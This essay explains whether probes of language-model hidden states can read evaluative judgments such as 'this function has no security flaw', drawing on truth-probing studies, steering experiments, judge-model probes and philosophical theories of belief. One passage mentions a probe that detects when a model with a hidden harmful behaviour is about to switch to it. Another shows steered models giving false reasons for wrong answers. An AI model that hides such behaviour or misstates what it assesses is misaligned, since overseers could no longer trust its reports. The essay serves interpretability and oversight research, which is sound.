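# Can a language model's evaluative judgments be probed like stored facts?

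## Stored facts, judgments and how a probe reads them

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model carries in its internal activity while it processes a text. A researcher records the numbers the model computes on many example texts, labels each text by some property, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the numbers alone. Since 2023, much of this work has been about truth. Given a sentence such as "Paris is in France", a classifier trained this way can often tell from the model's numbers whether the sentence is true, without the model having to answer anything. Researchers have more recently asked whether probing also works for judgments, where the model has to assess something it is given, and the answer is less settled.

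A language model reviewing the design of an AI system for a company might write "this safeguard is adequate", and one reviewing a programmer's code might write "this function has no security flaw". Anyone who may act on these sentences would like to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to them. The model may have worked out an assessment and reported it, or it may have produced the sentence because reviews tend to end that way.

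### Hidden states, directions and a probe worked by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the list as a shared channel that every layer adds to, so that at any depth it holds the original input plus everything added so far. These additions come from attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and from MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single position. The list at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, and in a model of modest size it might contain 4,096 numbers.

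A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each hidden state lies along it. One simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and true statements average (2, 1) while false ones average (0, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, 0). The cutoff is the midpoint between the averages, (1, 1). If a new statement's hidden state is (1.6, 3), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.6, 2), and the score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 1.2. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second number, 3, is far from the training averages, but it doesn't affect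 the score because the direction's second number is 0.

The link to truth comes only from the researcher's labels. If the researcher had sorted the same statements by length, the same subtraction would have produced a length direction.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it, for a probe of correct answers, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. Suppose three true statements score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2, and two false ones score 0.1 and −1.4. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Yet a cutoff at zero classifies only three of the five statements correctly, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks statements, not how well a particular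 cutoff separates them.

Researchers can also use the direction to intervene on the model, which is called steering. While the model runs, they add some multiple of the direction to the hidden state and check whether the output changes. In the toy example, adding (2, 0) to the average false state (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the average true state. If the model then treats false statements as true, the direction has some influence on its behaviour.

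### Stored facts and the first truth probes

The early truth probes targeted stored facts, which are claims about the world that a model learned in training and can recall without evidence in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this recall works in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with "Apple", and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell when they blocked the flow of information between chosen positions. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information associated with the subject ("Beats Music") to the hidden state at the end of the subject. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then passes to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. In the upper layers,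 attention uses the relation to pick the matching attribute from the information stored at the subject. Blocking the flow from the subject to the final position in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) complicated this account by finding four separate mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some of these mechanisms promote attributes of the subject other than the one queried.

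A model stores facts in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, but a probe reads the hidden states of one particular run, after a prompt has triggered recall. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives the example of Michael Jordan, whose link to basketball exists in the weights whether or not anyone has mentioned him. Beckmann tentatively compares that link to a belief someone holds while not thinking about it, and the state during the run to a belief in active use.

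Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the first truth probes. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, mostly by filling in templates from reference tables. A true sentence such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" was made false by taking the number from another row. They fed each sentence to a 32-layer model and recorded the hidden state at one of five depths. They then trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about particular topics. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. When asked directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7b averaged about 54%, barely above chance.

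Results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. With the standard cutoff, the probe on the 28th layer classified 64% of them correctly. Its AUROC of 0.76 shows that it ranked the sentences fairly well, but it classified too many as true, and a much stricter cutoff raised its accuracy to 71%. Some of the sentences were also hard to label as true or false. All three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter.

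In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used only statements that leave no such room, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They tested linear probes, including the difference of averages worked through above, on the LLaMA-2 family of models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. A probe that had only learned the vocabulary of arithmetic would be unlikely to do this. They also checked that the direction did not just measure how probable the text was. In negated sentences, the most probable continuation can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France.

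In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B with either random or trained weights. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 for all four kinds with trained weights. So the pattern the probes find comes from the model's training rather than from the probes themselves, at least for plain statements like these, though later experiments cast some doubt on how stable even these readings are.

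### What makes a judgment different

An evaluative judgment assesses a particular thing, either against a standard (correct, secure, adequate) or by how favourable it is. The prompt supplies the thing to be judged, such as a function to check for security flaws. That function may not have existed when training ended, so no weight in the model links it to "has no security flaw". The model does have relevant stored knowledge, for example that pasting a user's input straight into a database query is dangerous. But it has to apply that knowledge to the function during the run, if it does so at all.

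When a probe looks for traces of a stored fact being recalled, we can test separately whether the model is able to recall that fact. With a judgment, the model may never have compared the object with the standard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts a model's decision to refuse a question or make up an answer with the correctness of its answer. The model makes the decision itself, so something inside it must encode that decision. Correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which the model need not represent. In that study's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a margin within the noise. Security seems similar to correctness, because a function can be insecure without the model representing that it is.

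The two running examples also differ from each other. Whether a function has "no security flaw" is a matter of fact, because either some input lets an attacker do what the programmer meant to forbid or no input does. But the claim is hard to verify. One working attack refutes it, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove it, so any large collection of functions labelled "secure" probably includes a few with undiscovered flaws. If a probe correctly disagreed with the label on those functions, its answers would be scored as errors.

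"Adequate" has a further problem that better checking would not solve. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. Two engineers can agree on that figure and every other measurement but disagree about whether the filter is adequate, because one is thinking of a homework helper and the other of a system that answers questions about pathogens. The threshold for "adequate" depends on what the safeguard is for and what happens when it fails. If the prompt doesn't state the purpose, there may be no correct label.

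AUROC hides this. A probe that ranks safeguards perfectly from weak to strong would score 1.0 against both the lenient engineer's labels and the strict engineer's, since both engineers have drawn their line through the same ranking. The probe would have found a useful measure of strength, but it would give no evidence that the model had placed the line anywhere.

The early truth probes deliberately avoided these complications. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements, and set aside questions such as whether someone who says "I like that plan" is being honest. They acknowledged that such simple statements did not let them distinguish a truth direction from a direction for what is commonly believed. That ambiguity is harmless for "Paris is in France", but it could be a serious problem for a safeguard that looks like every other safeguard the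 industry calls adequate, because a probe might detect the common opinion rather than the model's own judgment.

Assessment against a standard is also distinct from favourability. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluative representation" to mean a representation of how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, as opposed to a descriptive property. Calling an ice cream good is evaluative in this sense, while calling it cold is descriptive. "Secure" doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model could rate a piece of malware as well written and free of flaws while strongly preferring not to work on it. Assessment and favourability are harder to separate in hidden states than in theory. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on which tasks a model chooses also distinguished true statements from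 false ones. A probe trained on "adequate" and "inadequate" might likewise pick up approval in general.

The last distinction is between a model's internal assessment and its response, which Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the judgment and the verdict in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. A model that judges a proposed answer correct may have to respond "Yes", "A", or, if asked whether the answer is incorrect, "No". So a wrong verdict can come from a wrong judgment or from an error in expressing a right one. Jang and colleagues test the second possibility by varying the instructions. The distinction assumes that there is a judgment behind the verdict, and philosophers and experimenters disagree about whether there is.

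### Decodable does not mean used

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the information has any causal role. Even if a probe separates secure functions from flawed ones with an AUROC of 0.95, we can't conclude that the model knows which functions are flawed or that it relies on that knowledge when it writes its review. Barez and colleagues list the ways this inference can fail. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, such as length, if the flawed functions in the dataset happened to be longer. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer. A sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by fitting noise, which is one reason to prefer linear probes and to compare them with probes trained on random labels.

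A model can contain information that its output contradicts. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance.

A medical study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*, comes closer to the running examples. It tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages. A panel of physicians judged that 144 of them described a hazard, and the model flagged 65 of those (45%). A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output.

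That claim is stronger than the numbers can support. A detection rate depends on the chosen cutoff and an AUROC does not, so they measure different things. The mix of messages is also a concern, because 132 of the 144 hazards came from vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that only distinguished invented vignettes from real messages would score about 0.83 on this collection. Some of the gap between that score and 0.982 probably reflects information about danger. But the probe learned from the physicians' labels, not the model's own conclusions, so it is unclear how much of that information is the model's own assessment.

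The steering results support the same conclusion. Basu and colleagues built a direction from the difference between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, and added it while the model wrote its answer. At the highest strength they tried, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses, leaving about three quarters uncorrected, and made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously caught.

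For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detects when a model with a hidden harmful behaviour is about to switch to it, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a monitor can raise the alarm without showing how the model reaches its decision. But finding out whether the model judged the safeguard adequate requires a test that intervenes on the model.

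Researchers can intervene by removing information or adding it. To remove it, they flatten the hidden state along the probe's direction, which in the toy example means giving every statement the same first number, and check whether the model's behaviour suffers. If it does, the information mattered, though a model with a second copy elsewhere may be unaffected. To add information, they steer the model by adding a direction to its hidden state. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and their negations, and added it while LLaMA-2-13B processed false translations from Spanish. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The difference of averages scored 0.85. A direction fitted by logistic regression, the textbook way to train a linear classifier, had much less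 effect, scoring 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

Successful steering shows that a direction influences the output, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text unrelated to truth, based only on whether the last word was likely or unlikely. It did poorly as a truth probe across their datasets but scored 0.70 when used for steering, perhaps because the true statements in those translations were also the probable ones. Similarly, if adding a vector turned "this safeguard is inadequate" into "this safeguard is adequate", it might have changed the model's assessment of the safeguard, or only made the model more likely to approve whatever it reviews.

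## The view that a judgment is an inner state a probe can find

Whether steering has changed a model's assessment or only its answer depends on what an assessment is. The account that suits probing best is the representational theory of belief, which says that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content that plays a certain role in reasoning and action. Suppose Ana believes that the bank closes at four. She leaves work early, tells a colleague to hurry, and works out that her cheque will have to wait if she misses the bus. Representationalists explain all of this by one state inside Ana with the content "the bank closes at four". The same state would help her pick a misleading time if she wanted to trick her colleague. On this view, the belief causes her tendencies to act and is distinct from them.

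The theory also gives a clear account of sincerity. A reviewer who writes "this safeguard is adequate" is lying if they have an inner state with the opposite content, sincere (though perhaps wrong) if the state matches the sentence, and bluffing if they have no such state either way. The same three possibilities apply to a language model's review, and the theory implies that something inside the model can be checked.

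The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the theory its best-known modern form. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply two of Fodor's requirements to language models: a representation must cause behaviour, and it must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. A probe on its hidden states classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This result alone is weak evidence, because the hidden states might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited the hidden states to change the board they seemed to represent, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new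 position.

The same doubt applies to code, because a flexible enough probe could learn to spot flaws from hidden states that only record the function's text. Fodor's second requirement matters here too. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT picks its moves partly through thousands of narrow rules. A model reviewing code might likewise react separately to a dangerous library call and a missing check, without combining these reactions into an assessment of the function.

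If beliefs are inner states, the obvious way to find them is to look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this approach is even more attractive for language models than for people. Economists can elicit people's honest opinions by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one such scheme, someone who reports confidence *x* in a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. A person who is 80% confident can expect 84 cents from reporting 0.8, but only 80 cents from reporting 1. Nobody can pay a language model in a way that gives it a reason to be honest, but researchers can read and edit every hidden state and restart the model from the same point repeatedly. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses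 when generating text.

Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution favoured reproduction rather than truth, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model might also track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. They don't claim that any model does, but they set out four conditions that a candidate state can meet to varying degrees.

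### Four conditions and a security verdict

Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right, because true beliefs are meant to explain why the model performs well, and a state that was usually wrong could not. The questions must also have settled answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Textbook cases of "this function has no security flaw" would qualify, but a probe would be most useful on subtle flaws, where nobody can be confident of either the label or the model's competence. In the textbook cases, being secure also coincides with other properties, such as resembling the examples in programming tutorials, just as truth coincides with common opinion on simple factual statements. "This safeguard is adequate" has no settled answer until someone states the safeguard's purpose.

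Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with each other, to extend to combinations of sentences, and to hold when sentences are rephrased. Early truth probes did badly on this. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to Azaria and Mitchell's data, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. "No security flaw" is a demanding case because it combines many claims. Suppose a probe gives a function a 0.9 probability of being free of each of ten kinds of flaw. The probability that it is free of all ten cannot exceed 0.9, and if the flaws are independent it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A probe that also returned 0.95 for "no security flaw" would be incoherent. Researchers can run this check without labels, before anyone has settled whether the function is secure. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that, similarly, we know the number of stars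 in the Milky Way is either odd or even without knowing which.

Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects. A probe for facts that was trained on cities should also work on numbers, and a probe for security that was trained on database code should at least also work on code that handles memory. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since a probe is most valuable in areas where we don't already know the answer. They also see weak evidence against it, because Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. A probe for a judgment could also be too uniform, since a direction that worked equally well for security, adequacy, grammar and politics might have nothing to do with security in particular.

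The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should choose the newspaper. In an equivalent test for security, researchers would push the model's assessment of a function towards "flawed" and then have it do something other than give a verdict, such as choose which of two functions to release or decide whether a function needs repair. Use seems harder to test for judgments than for facts. A stored fact bears on many tasks, but a model may form its assessment of a function only to write one sentence of a review, which leaves no other behaviour to test.

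Accuracy and use are therefore the hardest conditions to check for a judgment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief-like state must also stay stable as a conversation goes on.

### One axis for approval and assent

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report the most direct evidence for an inner state of judgment in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model, 175 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In one format the model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in the other it gave a number from 0 to 9. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which hidden states vary most. The method needs no labels, but Lu and colleagues chose the 134 statements for this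 step so that the model supported about half of them, which made it more likely that the main variation would be between supporting and opposing.

At layer 28, the resulting direction, called the judgment axis, accounted for 26.3% of the variation. Scores along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices, and no other component's correlation reached 0.3. The axes from the two answer formats correlated at 0.761, so the direction can't just encode the letter the model is about to write.

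Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis also encodes good and bad. They had the model choose between two words in an otherwise meaningless prompt. Steering along the axis strongly shifted choices such as "correct" or "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices such as "apple" or "banana". They also had the model sort 80 words into positive and negative and derived a valence axis from the hidden states. The words' scores on the valence axis and the judgment axis correlated at 0.964. To test true and false, they had the model label 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b", as right or wrong. Scores on the truth axis from this task correlated at 0.995 with scores on the judgment axis, and a similar test with 1,000 sums gave 0.988. Lu and colleagues concluded that one "Valence-Assent Axis" encodes both what the model treats as good and what it accepts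 as true.

These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. For example, the four hidden states (−2, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, 0) and (2, 0.1) score −2, −1, 1 and 2 along the direction (1, 0), and −1.9, −1.1, 1 and 2.1 along (1, 1). The directions are 45 degrees apart, but the two sets of scores correlate at 0.999 because the states barely differ in their second number. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the judgment axis correlated at only 0.640 with the truth axis and 0.556 with the valence axis. Unrelated directions in such a large space would correlate close to zero, so the axes do overlap. But 0.640 squared is about 0.41, so about 59% of the truth axis, measured by squared length, lies outside the judgment axis, and that part could contain whatever distinguishes "true" from "good".

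Lu and colleagues repeated the work on seven more models, four of them other sizes of Qwen2.5 (from 3 to 72 billion parameters) and one each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In all eight models, steering along the axis changed verdicts on value statements and ratings of whether news headlines were positive. The headline results are better evidence because Lu and colleagues had chosen the range of steering strengths by checking which ones changed the value judgments smoothly.

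In seven of the eight models, scores in the alphabet task predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth. Qwen2.5-3B got 69% of the statements right, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.999 for its own answers but only 0.719 for the truth. A probe for judgments should show this pattern, because it should match the model's answers even when they are wrong. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 78% correctly but whose scores had an AUROC of 0.999 for the truth and 0.938 for its own answers. It may have assessed the statements correctly without always answering accordingly, although a badly placed cutoff between "right" and "wrong" would produce the same pattern.

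Steering changed the reasons the models gave as well as their answers. Lu and colleagues asked the models 30 questions about the alphabetical order of words and 30 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and steered them towards or away from the correct answer. When steered away from it, the models gave more wrong answers and gave false reasons to support them. For example, the main model wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

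Another language model, checked against human experts, graded the reasoning. Moving from no steering to full steering towards the truth cut the odds that the model gave false reasoning for a false answer, relative to sound reasoning, by a factor of about 11 in the alphabet task and 19 in the factual one. In a third task, the model wrote arguments about 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth". Steering changed the arguments, but it changed the conclusions more. With full steering towards opposing the statements, 66.7% of the arguments still counted as sound, compared with 36.7% with full steering towards supporting them.

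This partly meets the use condition, since the axis influences the model's reasons as well as its verdicts. But steering against the truth also produced more answers that contradicted the correct reasoning the model had just written. In those cases the intervention seems to have changed the answer without changing the assessment. And when Lu and colleagues made the model answer first, the false reasons that followed may only have been a defence of that answer.

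### Reading the ratings of models that judge texts

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' output, so grading is a convenient setting for comparing a model's stated verdict with its hidden states. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, asked models which of two texts was better, for example which summary was more coherent. They completed the answer both ways, "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and subtracted the hidden state for one answer from the hidden state for the other. Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the summaries. They trained some probes on human preferences and built others without labels, by taking the main direction of variation among the differences.

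On a set of chatbot answers, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and beat prompting the same model for its choice. Across six further datasets and models from four families, the probes without labels beat prompting in every case except one, the smallest model. They usually beat prompting much larger models in the same family too. The model's hidden states apparently contained a better ranking than its answers gave. A gain from a probe without labels is better evidence of this than a gain from a labelled probe, which can learn the raters' standard from their ratings.

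Part of such a gain can come from rounding in the printed rating. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that judge models asked to rate single answers give most of them high marks, so good and bad answers often tie. They compared ratings on a 10-point scale with linear probes on the hidden state just before the rating. For the model Phi-4, the probe raised average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 0.74 to 0.80. But averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, also reached 0.80 without a probe. If the model puts most of its probability on 8 for one answer and splits it between 8 and 9 for another, the averages differ even though the printed rating may be 8 for both. With Qwen3 14B, however, the weighted average did worse than the printed rating (0.64 against 0.74) while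 the probe did better (0.78), so rounding doesn't explain all of the probes' gains. The probes were also mostly worse at matching reference ratings of single answers; for Phi-4, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested single ratings on four separate criteria in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries that human experts had also rated. Haldar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, and trained probes on the features that distinguished summaries the experts rated highly from the rest. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 held-out summaries, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative number means systematic disagreement.

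| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Probe on Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5's score | Probe on Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of eight cases, though the gains on relevance were small enough to be noise. The gain on fluency was large, but it may not show that the judges held more accurate judgments than they reported. The instructions for fluency told the judges to look for formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case. The judges may have applied that standard while the probes learned the experts' more forgiving one. If so, the gap reflects two meanings of "fluent", much like the two engineers' disagreement over "adequate".

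These results don't show that the judge models use the information the probes detect. Haldar and colleagues report only correlations. Maiya and colleagues removed their probe directions from the last token's hidden state at every layer and asked the models to judge again, but the F1 scores changed by at most 0.03. Other directions may carry the same information, or the probes may have detected something other than the judgment. The probes were applied after the text already contained a choice, and a model may represent whether a finished sentence is right differently from how it decides which sentence to write. These probes do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition but have not yet met their use condition.

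### A particular judgment or a leaning towards yes

In every task Lu and colleagues used to build their axes, the favourable answer was also the affirmative one ("support", "positive" or "right"). In code review, the favourable answer can be "no". Suppose a model answers "Is this function secure?" and "Does this function have a security flaw?" in separate runs. If it judges the function secure, a probe of that assessment should score high on both questions, while a probe of assent should score high on the first and low on the second. Data containing only the first question can't distinguish the probes, since both could reach an AUROC of 1.0. On the second question, with secure functions still counted as the positive examples, the assessment probe would stay at 1.0 and the assent probe would fall to 0.

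A related difficulty is separating assent from approval. "This function has a flaw" can be true and unwelcome, so a model that accepts it should score high for assent and low for approval. Lu and colleagues did not build their axes from statements like this, in which truth and goodness conflict. Representationalists need the distinction because belief and desire play different roles in action. A programmer who believes there is a flaw and wants there to be none will fix it. A direction that combines belief and desire can't be the belief itself. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that the mixing is not limited to one experiment.

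Some evidence from judge models also points to a general signal. Maiya and colleagues found that their label-free directions in Llama 3.1 70B were nearly the same across most of the six datasets. Probes from any of the other five datasets, including one about the order of events in a story, scored 0.77 on news summaries. In all these tasks, one completed answer is right and the other is wrong, so the direction probably measures something like "that's right" rather than coherence or good sense in particular. The probes trained with labels had almost unrelated directions and mostly transferred less well.

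Haldar and colleagues found more specific signals. They selected features twice for each criterion, on separate halves of the summaries. The two selections for the same criterion overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5, while selections for different criteria overlapped by 0.62 and 0.40, respectively. If the hidden states carried only a general sense of good and bad, these overlaps should have been similar within each model. The criteria therefore share a good deal, especially in Gemma 3, but the hidden states also carry information about the particular criterion.

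A representationalist can accept a shared direction and still hold that a model has particular judgments, because the theory doesn't require a separate direction for each belief. Belief is one attitude that can attach to any content, and Herrmann and Levinstein's tag is just as general. A direction that works for claims about both abortion and the alphabet is roughly what they would hope to find, as long as something else in the hidden states ties each tag to its content.

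Researchers could test that tie by putting two functions in one prompt and shifting the tag for only the first. If the model has a judgment about each, the shift should change its verdict on the first function and its willingness to repair or release it, but not its verdict on the second. If both verdicts move together, the direction controls a general readiness to approve. The steering experiments by Lu and colleagues gave the model one statement or question at a time, so their results are consistent with either possibility.

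## The view that belief is a pattern of dispositions, sometimes only partly present

A representationalist shifts a tag inside a model and then watches the model's behaviour for evidence about the state inside. Dispositionalists think the behaviour is closer to being the belief itself. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. For dispositionalists, to believe that the bank closes at four is to tend to act, reason and react as people with that belief typically do, and whatever goes on inside Ana to produce this pattern is only its cause. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it, even for someone who knows everything about her.

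### The stereotype for a belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel set out an influential version of the view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls its stereotype. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, concerning conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if the beer turns out to be gone. The rest are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. To have the belief is to match this stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter at the time. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere inner assent isn't enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand.

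Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being hot-tempered consists of tendencies such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly, and nobody expects to find a separate hot temper behind them.

The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know that he has beer and yet deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. His stinginess excuses the denial, so it doesn't count against his believing he has beer. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused departures from those that count against a belief, but he suggests asking how far the departure extends to other dispositions. A stingy Joe still goes to the fridge when he is thirsty himself, whereas if he denies having beer with no motive to lie, he will probably depart from the stereotype in other ways too. The same question arises when a language model's answers conflict, because an instruction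 to play a part or argue one side could excuse an answer that would otherwise count against a belief.

### Cases in between

In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argued that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. Moore and Botterill (2023) retell one of his examples, a slowly forgotten name, before criticising his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. At university you could say at once that your friend's name was Konstantin. Twenty years later you need some effort, though you can still pick the name from a list or correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. After another twenty years, only a strong hint brings it back. It is hard to say when you stopped believing that his name was Konstantin.

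Schwitzgebel gives the example of his own former telephone number, which he might be certain of after one prompt and have no idea about after another. As he points out, a falling level of confidence doesn't describe this well, because someone who was 60% sure of the number would be hesitant every time.

In other cases, people sincerely say one thing and act as if they believed another. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than it should. Another character, Ben, reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and realises he needs a new route, but the next morning he drives towards the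 bridge as usual.

Other philosophers have variously said that someone like Juliet believes what she sincerely affirms, believes the opposite, switches between the two, or believes both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all four answers. He compares Juliet to a computer that almost never crashes except after a print job. It is fair to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, "she believes the races are equally intelligent" is a fair answer to someone wondering which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a misleading one for a black student choosing a class. A careful description would give her tendencies without saying whether she has the belief.

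In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Schwitzgebel says that a full believer must also "walk the walk". So even if a language model's verdict on a safeguard were as sincere as Juliet's opinion, it would be only part of the pattern that makes up a belief.

### Superficialism and language models

Schwitzgebel calls his approach to belief superficial and considers this a merit. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he explains the term by comparing two accounts of what makes something a cat. A deep account might require a certain ancestry or DNA, while a superficial one would require only fur, four legs and a tendency to chase small animals. A superficial account of belief likewise identifies belief with a pattern on the surface, whatever produces that pattern. Schwitzgebel counts experiences and inferences as part of the surface, along with behaviour, but excludes brain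 states and the detailed workings of the mind.

*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends this view by asking why we care what other people believe. Its example is a friend's opinion of plaid dungarees. You want to know whether they would make a good birthday present and what she privately thinks of your boyfriend, who wears them. Her brain matters to you only because it supports her tendencies to react and think in such ways.

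Language models are a difficult case for Schwitzgebel because his account of belief includes phenomenal dispositions. He holds that an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer, however consistently it behaved. A model might therefore fall short of believing that Paris is the capital of France just because it isn't conscious. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious, so he introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and the cognitive ones that can be specified in terms of behaviour.

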